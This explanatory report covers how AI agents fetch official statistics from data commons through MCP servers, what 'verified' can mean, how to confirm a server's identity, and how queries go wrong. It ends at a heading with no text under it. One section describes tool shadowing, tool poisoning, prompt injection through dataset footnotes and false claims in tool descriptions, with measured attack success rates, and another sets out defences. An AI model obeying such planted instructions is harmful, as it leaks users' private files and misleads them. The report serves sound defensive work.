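# AI agents that fetch data from data commons: retrieval, verification and trust

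## What a data commons is and what "verified" means

A data commons is a shared collection of datasets that uses common identifiers and access rules and is open to many users and programs. Most such collections hold official statistics, such as population counts, prices, trade flows and unemployment rates. A publisher is the body that produced a dataset and is responsible for it, such as a national statistical office. An aggregator is a service that collects data from many publishers, converts them to a common form and redistributes them. Google's Data Commons, which dates from 2018, is a large aggregator.

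Since 2025 the owners of several large data collections have opened them to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A model without tools produces statistics by predicting likely words, and they are often wrong. Six models averaged 21.2% accuracy in a UNICEF test, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'ONU et Google lancent une plateforme de données pour l'IA*. An agent with access to a database can look the figure up instead. *StatGPT* introduces the International Monetary Fund's system of that name, in which the model writes queries to official agencies' databases and the user gets the figure the agency published.

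A figure that can be looked up is not necessarily reliable. Institutions describe data as "trusted", "validated" or "verified", and each word can cover several different claims. Knowing what happens between the question and the answer helps to separate these claims.

### From a question to a database and back

Suppose a user asks an agent for the unemployment rate among women in Kenya in 2023. The answer is one observation (a recorded value for one variable, place and date) in a dataset of thousands. The number means little without metadata, the information that describes data. Official bodies exchange much of their data in a standard called SDMX, spelled SDMx since 2026. *The Business Case for SDMx* (SDMx, 2026) distinguishes structural metadata (concepts, code lists and table designs) from reference metadata (explanatory text on methods, quality and sources). Programs find the value by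 identifiers, codes with one fixed meaning, such as KEN for Kenya and F for female. They request it through an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses and rules for getting data from another program.

Each API has its own rules, so a developer who wanted an agent to use ten databases had to write ten connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives agents one way to reach them all. An MCP server is a program that uses the protocol to offer tools and data to agents. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, an offshoot of the Linux Foundation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have adopted it, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. In the same article, Luke Keller, chief innovation officer of the US Census Bureau, compared it to a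 "switchboard operator" and warned that it is only "one of many answers".

The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* sets out the whole path for Data360, the bank's catalogue of development data. For the Kenyan question it runs roughly like this:

1. The user's AI application connects to the MCP server and receives a list of tools. It also loads a text of instructions for the model from the server, which the World Bank marks as required.
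2. The model calls a search tool with "unemployment" and Kenya. The server passes the search to the Data360 API and returns matching indicators, with a note on whether each one covers Kenya and up to what date.
3. The model picks an indicator and asks which years and breakdowns exist.
4. The model requests the value, using the codes for Kenya, women and 2023. The server fetches the rows, keeps only the columns that the World Bank considers essential for a language model, and sends those back.
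5. The model writes a sentence around the number.

Choosing an indicator takes judgement. The World Bank's main database includes unemployment both as a modelled estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and as a national estimate. The two can differ for the same country and year, even though both are official figures.

### The networks in use

Google's Data Commons copies data from many publishers into one knowledge graph, a database of things (places, variables, sources) and the relations between them. A user can then compare diabetes rates from one agency with incomes from another without reconciling two sets of codes. This requires converting the publishers' data before it reaches the user. *Data Commons* (2023) explains, for example, that the service uses Wikidata, a crowd-sourced database that no statistical office runs, to recognise administrative areas. Data Commons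 (2025) released open-source tools that handle the first stage of importing datasets in SDMX form.

Google released an MCP server for this collection on 24 September 2025. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) presented it as a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. At first, developers had to run the server on their own machines. On 9 February 2026, *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announced a version that Google hosts and anyone can use with a free key.

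Other organisations can build separate collections on the same software. The United Nations used it to build the UN System Data Commons, which replaced its UNData portal on 17 September 2026 and which agents can query through MCP. UNECA's *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users’ fingertips* (2026) reports that the platform has nearly 44 million data points from 26 UN entities. However, *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, states that 26 entities had committed to the platform but data from nearly 20 were available at launch. The UN wants 80% of the UN system's statistical datasets on the platform by 2027. Google's charitable arm gave $2 million towards the platform, but it runs on a server that the UN manages.

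With Data360, by contrast, one institution, the World Bank, runs the catalogue, the API and the MCP server. The World Bank is adopting MCP as a standard interface for the data it prepares for AI. However, the modelled unemployment estimates it hosts come from the ILO, so for that figure the World Bank is also an aggregator.

National bodies offer smaller services. The US Census Bureau has put an MCP server on GitHub that users can connect to their own models, though in early 2026 it covered only part of the bureau's data. France's data.gouv.fr and India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (MoSPI) also have MCP servers. They are quite different for an auditor because the French site is a portal that lists files from many public bodies, whereas MoSPI compiles national statistics itself and is responsible for them.

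### The "Global Trusted Data Commons"

Eight international organisations sponsor the SDMX standard: the Bank for International Settlements, the European Central Bank, Eurostat, the ILO, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, the United Nations and the World Bank. At the 2025 SDMX global conference in Rome, they agreed on a joint statement about AI. In one of its two wordings, published on the SDMX website, the sponsors "will be working together to build a Global Trusted Data Commons" with national partners, legal experts and technology leaders, so that official statistics become discoverable, machine-readable and usable worldwide.

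In the other, weaker wording, the SDMx sponsors promise to pursue the same aims by means that include "investigating a Global Trusted Data Commons" and MCP technologies. This version is undated but probably later, because it uses the new spelling of the standard's name, which the newsletter of SDMx (2026) introduced in June. An SDMx news summary that also uses the new spelling still describes the sponsors as "aiming to build" the commons. Neither version of the statement includes a design, budget or date for the commons.

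By late November 2026 there was no sign of a working system. The June newsletter presented the statement as a commitment and reported no launch. The AI chapter of the business case, dated 29 June, does not mention the commons. The SDMX news page listed no launch in late November either.

Some parts that such a commons would need already exist. SDMX runs a Global Discovery Service, a central catalogue of web services that follow the standard, and a resolver that leads from a permanent identifier to the authoritative version of a data structure. The catalogue started with structures, and data services were due to follow in 2026. A program can use a structure to work out what the columns and codes in an unemployment table mean, but it has to get the unemployment rate from elsewhere. Members of SIS-CC, a community that develops shared statistical software, are working on MCP services, according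 to the announcement of the *MODS-OECD-ADB Global Workshop 2026*. PARIS21's *Feasibility study for an international meta data platform* describes a parallel plan for a global metadata platform that would help people and AI systems find out who produces which dataset, while all data stay with their producers.

The UN platform comes closest to what the phrase suggests. The UN is one of the eight sponsors, but the platform is its own project, and the sponsors do not appear to have presented it as their joint commons. For now, anyone building an agent has to choose among separate networks with different hosts.

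### Four claims in one word

Calling an agent's figure "verified" can mean any of four things. Origin means the data come from the named publisher. Integrity means the data are unchanged since the publisher released or signed them. Correctness means the data are true, current and suited to the question. Faithfulness means the agent's answer reports the retrieved data accurately and adds nothing to them.

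Descriptions of the services tend to support one or two of these. Le Monde Informatique reports that data on the UN platform keep their original source and that UN statisticians and technical experts validate them, which supports claims about their origin and, in part, their correctness. According to the World Bank, every value that its server returns comes from Data360, "mitigating the risk of hallucination". This assurance covers where the server gets its values, but not what the model then writes.

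To illustrate the differences, suppose a national statistical office reports an unemployment rate of 6.2% for March, and a user asks an agent for that rate.

Suppose the agent's server takes its data from an imitation site, whose owner has posted a private estimate of 6.2% under the office's name. The number happens to be right, nobody has altered the file since, and the agent repeats the number exactly, so only the claim that it came from the office is false. The user comes to no harm this month, but the site's owner can post any number next month.

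Integrity can fail by accident. The office published 6.24%, and an aggregator's import program rounded it to 6.2%. The agent reports the figure as received. That figure still comes from the office and is correct to one decimal place, but it is not the figure the office released. A digital signature on the original file (a cryptographic check that fails if any character changes) would not match the new file, just as it would not match a file with a forged number.

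Data can be incorrect at the source. If the office weighted its survey wrongly and the rate was really 6.6%, the user gets the wrong rate even though the file is authentic and unaltered and the agent quotes it accurately. Correctness also depends on whether the figure suits the user's purpose. A raw rate of 6.2% may be accurate and still mislead someone comparing March with February, because it includes the usual seasonal swings, which statisticians remove before making such comparisons.

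Finally, the agent may retrieve the genuine, unaltered and accurate 6.2% and write that "6.2% of adults were out of work". The unemployment rate is a share of the labour force, which includes only people who have work or are looking for it. If six adults in ten belong to the labour force, the unemployed make up about 3.7% of all adults. The agent's sentence is false, but a program that only compares numbers would pass it because 6.2% matches the database.

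### Who controls each link

Different people hold the links on which these four properties depend.

| Link | Who controls it | What the agent's operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Producing and revising the figure | The publisher | Choose which publisher to rely on |
| Importing, converting and recoding | The aggregator, where there is one | Query the publisher directly, or compare the two |
| Database and API | The host of the collection | Keep a record of what came back |
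| MCP server | Google, the UN or the World Bank for the servers they run; the operator for a self-hosted copy | Run a copy, where the code is public |
| Language model | Usually the company that sells access to it | Choose the model and test it |
| Permissions, added instructions, checks on the answer | The operator | Set them |

The publisher has the most influence over correctness. The OECD (2026), for example, updated its statistical quality framework in November to protect the credibility of its statistics as AI changes how people produce and use them. An operator can consider such a framework when choosing a source but cannot enforce it. Origin and integrity depend on the publisher and on everyone who handles the data afterwards, and the operator can only examine the evidence they pass along. Often several parties handle the data between the publisher and the operator. Keller remarked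 that "a lot of our data reaches the public through indirect sources", a problem Keller thinks language models amplify.

Faithfulness is the property that the operator can influence most, and the hosts leave checking it to the people who use the answers. Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, last updated on 16 November 2026, ends with a request to double-check responses. According to Сизов, Prem Ramaswami, who leads Google's Data Commons team, told TechCrunch that models can misread nuances and that a person should always review the results before citing or publishing them.

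Running one's own MCP server gives an operator only limited control. A self-hosted copy of the Data360 server still takes every value from the World Bank's API, so the operator controls the server but not the source of the data. Through their hosted servers, the World Bank and Google supply the model with instructions as well as data, and whoever runs the server can change those instructions. Control can also pass to a host without any decision by the operator. Before Google launched its hosted service in February 2026, people who used Data Commons through an extension to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, ran the server on their own computers. Moscoe told them that the extension would update itself and connect to Google's server the next time they started the program, with no action on their part.

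## Choosing a data server and limiting what a hostile one can do

An agent can query only the MCP servers that someone has connected to it. Usually the operator installs a package or enters the server's web address in the AI application's settings, and after that the model has access to the server's tools in every session. The operator therefore needs to find out who runs a server before connecting it.

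### Unofficial servers and proof of identity

A server's name is weak evidence of who built it. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a 2026 US General Services Administration (GSA) report by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, identifies several unofficial MCP servers for Census data. It also identifies one for USAspending, the federal database of grants, contracts and loans, that was built without the agency's involvement. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, lists third-party servers with names such as usaspending-gov-mcp and sam-gov-mcp. There is no sign that they are malicious, but anyone could have chosen those names.

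Like the Census Bureau, the Government Publishing Office has an official server, which covers its collection of congressional documents and federal statutes, according to FedScoop. The GSA team put its own USAspending server on GitHub as a demonstration, although the Treasury runs the database. A GitHub search for USAspending can therefore return both a private developer's server and the GSA prototype, neither of which is a Treasury service.

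An honest unofficial server can still give wrong answers, because its developer may not know the quirks of the data. The GSA team gives the example of PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Most measures in the 2023 release come from a 2021 survey, which the team learned from documentation on a third-party site, not from the CDC's methodology page. A developer who missed this could build a server that dates most figures two years too late. Users still have good reason to want servers, which raised accuracy from 18% to 95% in the GSA pilot.

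The simplest way to confirm who runs a server is to follow the link to it from the publisher's website. For a hosted server, the agent's operator can also check the domain in the address. Only US government bodies can hold a .gov domain, for example. A package that runs on the operator's own machine has no such address, so the operator has to check that the publisher's website links to the account that released it.

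The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, makes proof of control a condition of listing. A publisher who logs in through GitHub gets a server name that begins with "io.github" and the account name. To use an organisation's name, the publisher must be an owner of that organisation's account, which prevents ordinary members from overwriting its servers. A publisher who wants a name based on a web domain goes through these steps:

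1. The publisher generates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public.
2. It places the public key in the domain's DNS records (the internet's directory of domain names) or in a file at a fixed address on its website.
3. It signs a login message with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.

In the MCP Registry, a server name beginning "gov.census" would show that whoever controls census.gov had published the entry. A GitHub-based name containing "census" would show only that somebody had opened an account with that word in its name. Neither name is evidence that the code is safe or the figures are right. Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, staff remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The registry was still a preview in late November 2026, with a warning that its data might be reset.

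The MCP Registry's documentation directs AI applications to other catalogues built on it, some of which are more selective. Publishers must email a request to appear in GitHub's registry, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, distinguishes official, verified servers from community contributions in its catalogue. An operator who relies on such labels is trusting a company's judgement about what counts as official.

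An API key identifies the user to the host but does not identify the host to the user, so a user who enters a key into an imitation server has given it away. Using a separate key for each server is safer, because a stolen key then opens only one service. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55% asked for no credentials, which is reasonable for servers that provide public statistics.

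### Central vetting

Mendoza and colleagues propose a two-level system for the US government. Each agency would keep its own registry and manage deployment, access and security for its servers. A central "registry of registries" would combine the agencies' lists, so an AI application could find any federal server with one query and then connect to it directly. The central registry would hold descriptions and addresses but run no servers. Mendoza and colleagues suggest that Data.gov, the federal catalogue of datasets, or an office of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could host it.

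The main argument for central vetting is that a registry can refuse to list a server until it meets a standard. The GSA team suggests accuracy tests with published results, a security review and an agreed procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Users would no longer have to investigate each server themselves, and an unofficial server could not appear in the list under an agency's name.

The argument against central approval is that it causes delay. The report warns that too much centralisation creates bottlenecks and slows deployment, so it leaves each agency in charge of its own registry. But it also calls for a central team to approve new servers, and every agency would have to wait for that team. Without central approval, the combined list would be only as reliable as the least careful agency. A review also covers a server only as it was that day, and its owner can change it afterwards.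 The report does not say who would decide which servers are trusted, who would correct an inaccurate one or how users would hear about it.

### Data spaces: identity checks in both directions

A registry helps a user check a server, and in a data space the provider also checks the user. In *Sharing data better makes AI work better and vice versa*, Turkmayali (2026) describes data spaces as a way for independent organisations to exchange data under agreed rules while each keeps control of its own. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), which develops standards for data spaces, has published a position paper on how agents could take part in them.

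Turkmayali (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*, summarises the scheme. Each agent carries a digital credential that links it to an organisation with legal liability for it. Before any exchange, the connector (the software through which participants trade data) verifies six things:

- the liable organisation
- the particular agent session
- the model behind the agent
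- the outside tools it may use
- the purpose for which it wants the data, which must fit the provider's usage policy
- its level of assurance, backed by test certificates or accreditations.

If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second inherits the same purpose and limits. Data can carry credentials too. *Data spaces provide the governance layer AI needs* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes datasets that come with certificates of quality and conformity, which the recipient can check without contacting the issuer.

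Requiring credentials makes imitation harder than on an open network, because an impostor would need a credential in somebody else's name. It also makes members who misbehave identifiable and liable. It does not stop an accredited member from sending bad data or text with hidden instructions, and Turkmayali lists prompt injection among the risks that agents bring to data spaces. IDSA allows for several trust anchors (bodies whose statements participants accept), so each participant still has to decide whom to believe.

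There is little evidence so far that the scheme works for agents. In a pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated the terms of data trades in around 80 seconds and reached agreement about 95% of the time. These figures measure how well the agents negotiate and don't show whether the identity checks keep impostors out. IDSA has no agreed specification yet for declaring that an agent acts for an organisation. In *From Data Spaces to Agent Spaces*, Polleres, Rincon-Yanez and colleagues (2026), who are academics outside the association, call the integration of data spaces with AI agents "unclear".

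Checks on users are worthwhile for confidential company or health data. Anyone may use published statistics for any purpose, so there the checks would mostly shut people out. A data commons could adopt only the part of the model that makes servers prove their identity, without asking the same of users.

### Private gateways to public statistics

The OECD worries about a different kind of exclusion. Official statistics are a public good in the economic sense, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using them. In a July 2026 article, the OECD argues that AI is putting pressure on the second property. The figures stay free, but "meaningful access" is moving to premium assistants, paid interfaces and infrastructure that a few companies or countries host, so people could lose access in practice even if nobody decided to exclude them.

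The article's main figure is that one country hosts about half of the world's secure internet servers. This shows that hosting is concentrated, but it does not measure how many people now depend on a paid assistant to find a statistic. That dependence is a plausible concern, but the OECD has not shown how large the problem is.

Open servers help prevent any single company from controlling access to the figures. With the Census Bureau's public code, for example, people can use a model that runs on their own computer. The GSA team recommends that agencies publish their server code to improve transparency and adoption. But it considers the current set-up work "impractical for the general public". A hosted server removes that work, but the host can change the terms. Even if every statistical office ran a free server, most people would probably still reach it through a commercial assistant, and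 the company that runs the assistant would decide which servers to offer.

### How a server can mislead an agent

An agent that uses a public data server may also have access to its user's files or email, and a hostile server can try to reach those through the agent. Mendoza and colleagues write that servers for public data do not face the same risks as servers for sensitive internal systems, but this is true only of the data on the server, which are already public.

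The attacks work because a model reads whatever its servers send. Each server's list of tools describes the tools and their inputs in plain language. The agent framework, the software that links the model to its tools, copies this text into the model's context (the text the model works from). Tool results enter the context in the same way. MCP has no label that would let the model distinguish an operator's instructions from text supplied by a server.

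In an attack that security researchers call tool shadowing, a hostile server can imitate a trusted one by offering a tool with the same or a nearly identical name. A call for an unemployment rate can then go to the hostile server, and the user sees a figure that appears to come from the statistical office.

Misleading tool descriptions take two forms. In tool poisoning, the description contains instructions, for example to send a private file somewhere before answering. A description can also contain a false claim. The owner of a trade database could write that a competing database has been discontinued. An agent that believed this would choose the owner's data while doing exactly what its user asked.

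Prompt injection can also arrive with the data. Statistical datasets include free text such as footnotes, notes on methods and category labels. An attacker who can write to one of these fields can insert an instruction, and even an honest server may pass it on. Collections with many contributors are more exposed because more people can write to them.

### How often the attacks succeed

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 set-ups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface) against 45 attack scenarios. They connected each agent to a legitimate server, with tools for reading files and sending web requests, and to a malicious one. They then planted a secret in the agent's workspace, gave the agent a harmless task and watched for calls that served the attacker.

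Under a broad definition of success, the attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, about 3% of the total. In most of the other successes, the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server that could not pass anything on, although a real attacker's tool could have.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Nine of the 12 set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected the tool descriptions for attacks. In four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it explicitly identified the prompt injection and then carried it out.

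The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are safer. An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit in that benchmark. Shaikh and Montaruli found that Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks better than its older ones, but the attack success rate for Mistral's large model doubled between versions, from 21.6% to 43.7%. An operator therefore has to test the specific model it uses. Even a low score needs caution, because the scenarios come from published techniques that may have been in some models' training data, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model.

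Better models help less against attacks on the way tools register. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models with three newer ones on tools that web pages offer to agents. Two registration attacks succeeded every time against the older models, and their success rates still averaged 94% and 100% against the newer ones. Among attacks that used misleading wording, the success rate of one fell from 74% to 59% and that of another from 35% to 17%, while a third stayed at 36%.

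A false description can be just as effective even if it contains no instructions. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, gave an agent 72 choices between two software packages. In each pair, one publisher's description contained a false statement about the other's package, for instance that its developers had stopped work on it. The false statement misled the agent all 72 times. Across 13 other agents, it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates ranging from almost never to almost always depending on the model. An agent that chooses between two statistical servers by their descriptions is in much the same position, although the study tested software packages, not datasets.

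### Defences and what they leave uncovered

Operators should not expect framework makers to solve this for them. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five vulnerability reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted, so the operator has to make sure they deserve that trust.

**Pinned versions.** A server can behave well until an operator approves it and then change. Pinning means accepting only the approved version. For a server that runs locally, the operator can pin the exact code, as Docker does by tying each server it builds to a specific commit (a recorded state of the code). For a hosted server, the operator can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of every tool description and stop if any description changes. None of the frameworks in the study does this.

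Pinning does not protect against a server that was hostile from the start, or against hostile text in its results. An operator also cannot pin the code behind a hosted server, which may return different data under the same descriptions. Pinned local code misses security fixes until somebody approves an update.

It therefore matters how carefully the operator reads the descriptions before approving them. Automatic scanning is a limited substitute. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name.

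**Typed fields.** *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) protects agents that have to act on untrusted text by relying on the fact that a number cannot contain a command. One model reads the text but has no control over the agent's actions. It can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer fixed in advance. A second model chooses the actions using those values, without seeing the text.

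| Agent and source of the hostile text | Model | Attack success without / with the defence | Tasks completed without / with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent, product reviews | GPT-4o | 31.7% / 0% | 21.8% / 22.4% |
| Calendar agent, emails | GPT-4o | 63.0% / 0% | 90.0% / 91.0% |
| Software repair agent, bug reports | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% / 0% | 68.3% / 45.0% |

Statistical data suit this method well. An observation consists of a number, a date and a few codes from known lists, so an ordinary program can check the types without a second model. But the check does not detect false numbers, and Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent deception.

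Typed fields also discard explanations. The paper attributes the repair agent's lower score to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports, and notes on methods are similarly important for statistics. If a country changed its labour survey in 2021, a note about the change may be the only warning against comparing 2020 with 2022. Codes can replace some of these notes. SDMX, for example, has codes for provisional values, estimates and breaks in a series.

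**Separating data from instructions.** Some text has no suitable code. In the Dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the model that plans and calls tools never reads untrusted text. Another model can summarise a footnote, and the system shows the summary to the user but not to the planning model. The agent therefore cannot act on what the footnote says. For instance, it could not use the notes on two unemployment series to pick the more suitable one.

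Tool descriptions remain a gap in this design, because the planning model needs them to choose a tool. An operator who uses only a few tools can close the gap by replacing the server's descriptions with their own. This takes work, and the operator loses the publisher's guidance, such as the instructions the World Bank's server supplies with its data.

Separation also fails against false claims, because they are data, not instructions. Louck and colleagues tried labelling every description with its publisher's name so that the agent would read it as one party's opinion, but all 72 attacks still worked. Attaching a valid digital signature only reduced the number to 69, since a signature can confirm who published a package but not whether the publisher's claims about a competitor are true.

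Louck and colleagues had more success with a rule that publishers may make claims about their own product but not about anyone else's. When they used the rule to decide which entries to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. On the 13 further agents, deleting the sentences that broke the rule cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. The rule does not cover publishers' lies about themselves, so a server that falsely describes its own data as complete and current would pass.

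**Least privilege.** An agent should have only the tools and access its task requires. The thefts in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment depended on an agent that could both read files and send data out. An agent that looks up statistics doesn't need to read files or send data anywhere except to the data server. If it can't read private files, a hostile server can steal much less through it.

An agent whose only tools come from a malicious server can still leak information it already has, because the server receives everything the agent puts in a call to those tools. In 1,067 of the successful attacks, the agent put the attacker's address into such a call. A journalist's questions about an unpublished story could leak in the same way. Asking the user to approve each call helps only partly. The framework Agno offers this option, but it doesn't show the user the description that prompted the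 call.

The simplest way to isolate servers from each other is to reject duplicate tool names. The Pydantic AI framework does this, which blocked all 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate name and helped lower its overall attack rate to 16.6%. An attacker can get around the rule by using a slightly different name.

A stricter design gives each server its own session, so that one server's descriptions cannot influence calls to another. A sandbox, by contrast, limits the damage code can do but still lets the model read hostile text. Isolation becomes harder when a question needs data from two servers, such as the number of unemployed people from one and the labour force from the other. The operator can then allow only typed values to pass between the sessions. A hostile server in its own session can still return a wrong number for the right country and year.

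## Turning a question into a data query

Once an operator has connected a data server, the agent has to turn the user's words into codes that the server accepts. Suppose the user asks, "Which US state has the highest unemployment rate?" The question doesn't specify a month, a source, or whether to remove seasonal swings. The agent has to make these choices before it can fetch a number, and a wrong choice usually produces a plausible answer rather than an error message.

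### The tools on Google's server

Google's Data Commons server offers six tools, which Data Commons lists in documentation updated on 16 November 2026:

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| search_indicators | Variables that match a subject or place |
| search_child_indicators | Variables for the places inside a larger one, such as US states |
| get_variable_metadata | A variable's sources and available dates |
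| get_observations | Values for a given place |
| get_child_observations | Values for all places of one type inside a larger one |
| get_multi_entity_observations | Values that link places, such as rice exports from Sri Lanka to Australia |

The state question needs three of these: search_child_indicators, get_variable_metadata and get_child_observations. Google also supplies "skills", written procedures for common kinds of question, including one for comparing places within a larger place.

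The documentation doesn't explain how the server matches place names or chooses between sources. Google (2025) released the code of an earlier version under an open licence, and it shows how that version did both. That version had only two tools, one for searching and one for fetching. ARJ999 (2025), in *Data Commons MCP Server*, reposted it with its instructions for models on Glama, a directory of MCP servers.

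At least some of that text is still in use. Data Commons' *Configure the MCP server*, updated on 9 November 2026, quotes an instruction to search for "World" when a user asks a general question about the available data. That wording hasn't changed since 2025, but the rules for choosing sources may have, so an auditor should compare them with the code in Google's public repository.

### Finding the variable

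The agent first calls search_child_indicators to look for "unemployment rate" among US states. The server returns candidate variables, and the model has to pick one. The candidates may include rates for women or young people, so the model can choose an unemployment rate for the wrong group. In the 2025 version, a search returned at most ten results by default, so the right variable could be missing.

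According to the 2025 instructions, Data Commons may use one identifier for a statistic at country level and another for the same statistic at state level. An agent that finds the national unemployment rate and reuses its identifier for the states may get nothing back. The instructions therefore required models to search first and never guess an identifier.

Then the agent has to check whether every state has data. In the 2025 version, the model did this by searching for the parent place and a sample of five or six varied places inside it. If a sampled place had data, the model was to assume that all places of that type did.

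The assumption that a sample of places represents the rest can fail badly. For countries, the instructions suggested sampling the USA, China, Germany, Nigeria and Brazil. The Data Commons */v2/observation* page lists every country with data for one variable, the number of women and girls in the population. The list has only 60 entries, and it includes both France and metropolitan France. All five sampled countries are on it, so an agent that followed the instructions would have concluded that every country had data, although Malaysia, Singapore and more than a hundred others had none.

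The new tool for finding places within a larger place may have made manual sampling unnecessary, but the documentation doesn't state whether it checks every place. An operator can catch gaps by counting the places that have values. If the agent asks for data on US states and receives values for fewer than 50, it should report which states are missing before it names the one with the highest value.

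### Matching the place

The server also has to convert place names into identifiers, such as country/USA for the United States and geoId/06 for California. According to the 2025 instructions, a search for "Scotland" could return Scotland County in the United States, and a search for "New York" could return the state when the user meant the city. The model was therefore supposed to add context, as in "Scotland, UK" or "New York City, USA".

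A wrong match produces no error message if the wrong place also has data. A user who has just seen the state ranking might ask, "And Washington?" Both Washington State and Washington, DC have an unemployment rate, so either would give a believable answer. In the 2025 version, the response included the name and type of each matched place. A program can use these to confirm that the match is a state and not a city or county.

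The 2025 search dropped place names that matched nothing and continued with the rest. A comparison of three places could therefore become a comparison of two, and the user would find out only if the model reported the omission.

### Choosing the source

With get_variable_metadata, the agent can see which sources have data for the variable and for which dates. The underlying API can also provide the unit, the measurement method and the period that each value covers. Another field marks values that Data Commons calculated itself, such as by combining figures for smaller places. An agent should not attribute such a value to a statistical office, because the office may never have published it.

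Sources often disagree. The Data Commons' */data* page shows the API's response to a request for Canada's latest population:

| Dataset | Date | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada | 2021 | 36,991,981 |
| Wikidata | June 2023 | 40,000,000 |
| OECD regional statistics | 2023 | 40,083,484 |
| World Bank, World Development Indicators | 2024 | 41,288,599 |
| Statistics Canada, by age and gender | 2025 | 41,651,653 |

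The API returns all five figures and leaves the choice to the user. The 2025 MCP server made the choice itself, using these rules:

1. Take the source that has data for the most places.
2. If sources tie, take the one with the most observations.
3. If they still tie, take the one with the most recent observation.

If sources were still tied, the code used the API's order. The response named the chosen source and listed the rest as alternatives. The agent could choose a different source by sending its identifier.

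Under these rules, the wording of a request can change the answer. If an agent asks for Canada's "latest" population, each source supplies one observation for one place, so the rules choose the source with the most recent date, and the answer is 41,651,653. If the agent asks for all years and takes the last one, the rules choose the source with the longest series. That would probably be the World Bank's, which starts in 1960 and has 41,288,599 as its last value here. The two answers differ by about 363,000 people.

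For the state question, coverage matters more than recency. A source with annual figures for all 50 states would rank above one with last month's figures for 49. None of the rules depends on whether a source is a statistical office, so a crowd-sourced dataset with wide coverage could rank first.

Restricting the agent to one publisher helps, but a single publisher can still have conflicting figures. The same documentation page gives two recent populations for Alpine County, California, both from the US Census Bureau. One is 1,616, from the five-year survey ending in 2024, and the other is 1,043, from the bureau's population estimates for 2025. The survey covers only a sample of households, so it is unreliable for such a small county. An operator has to know that the population estimates are better for a head count.

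Overriding the default has drawbacks too. In the 2025 code, the response to an override omitted the alternative sources, so the agent couldn't see whether they disagreed. If the requested source had no data, the agent received an empty result with no explanation. Google's developers had left a note in the code to reconsider how to report this. An operator who sets a fixed source should also record the dataset's name, because Data Commons' two APIs identify the same World Bank dataset by different numbers.

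### Choosing the date and fetching the values

If the agent sends no date, the 2025 version returns the latest observation for each place, and these can come from different years even within a single source. In the response for California, one Census Bureau series ends in 2019 for Alameda County and in 2018 for Alpine County. An OECD series has figures for women up to 2023 for Canada but only up to 2020 for Mexico.

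The agent can now call get_child_observations. The example below uses the real tool name with invented states, sources and figures, and it simplifies the other labels:

```
REQUEST
tool:      get_child_observations
variable:  unemployment rate
parent:    country/USA
type:      State
date:      latest
source:    (empty, so the server chooses)

RESPONSE
source:    Source 1
State A    2026-09    5.6
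State B    2026-10    5.4
State C    (no observations)
...
other sources:  Source 2 (48 places), Source 3 (41 places)
```

State A has the highest rate, but its figure is for September, whereas State B's is for October. If State A's rate fell to 5.3% in October, State B's was higher that month, and State C's might be higher than both. The agent should therefore repeat the request for the most recent month in which Source 1 covers every state. If Source 1 has no recent data for State C, the agent can try Source 2 for all the states. It should not fill the gap with a single figure from another source, which may use a different method.

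Data Commons has no ranking tool, so the model must sort the values itself unless the operator supplies a program to do it. The answer should give the state, the rate, the month and the source, and mention any state without data. A reader can then repeat the query and see which choices the agent made.

An operator can write such rules into the agent's instructions. Organisations that run their own Data Commons can also replace the instructions for each tool, for example to require a named month in every ranking. Data Commons notes that most agents ignore the server's general instruction file, so a rule belongs in the relevant tool's file. The model may still not follow an instruction, so the operator can also use a program to reject any ranking request without a fixed date.

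### Letting the model write database queries

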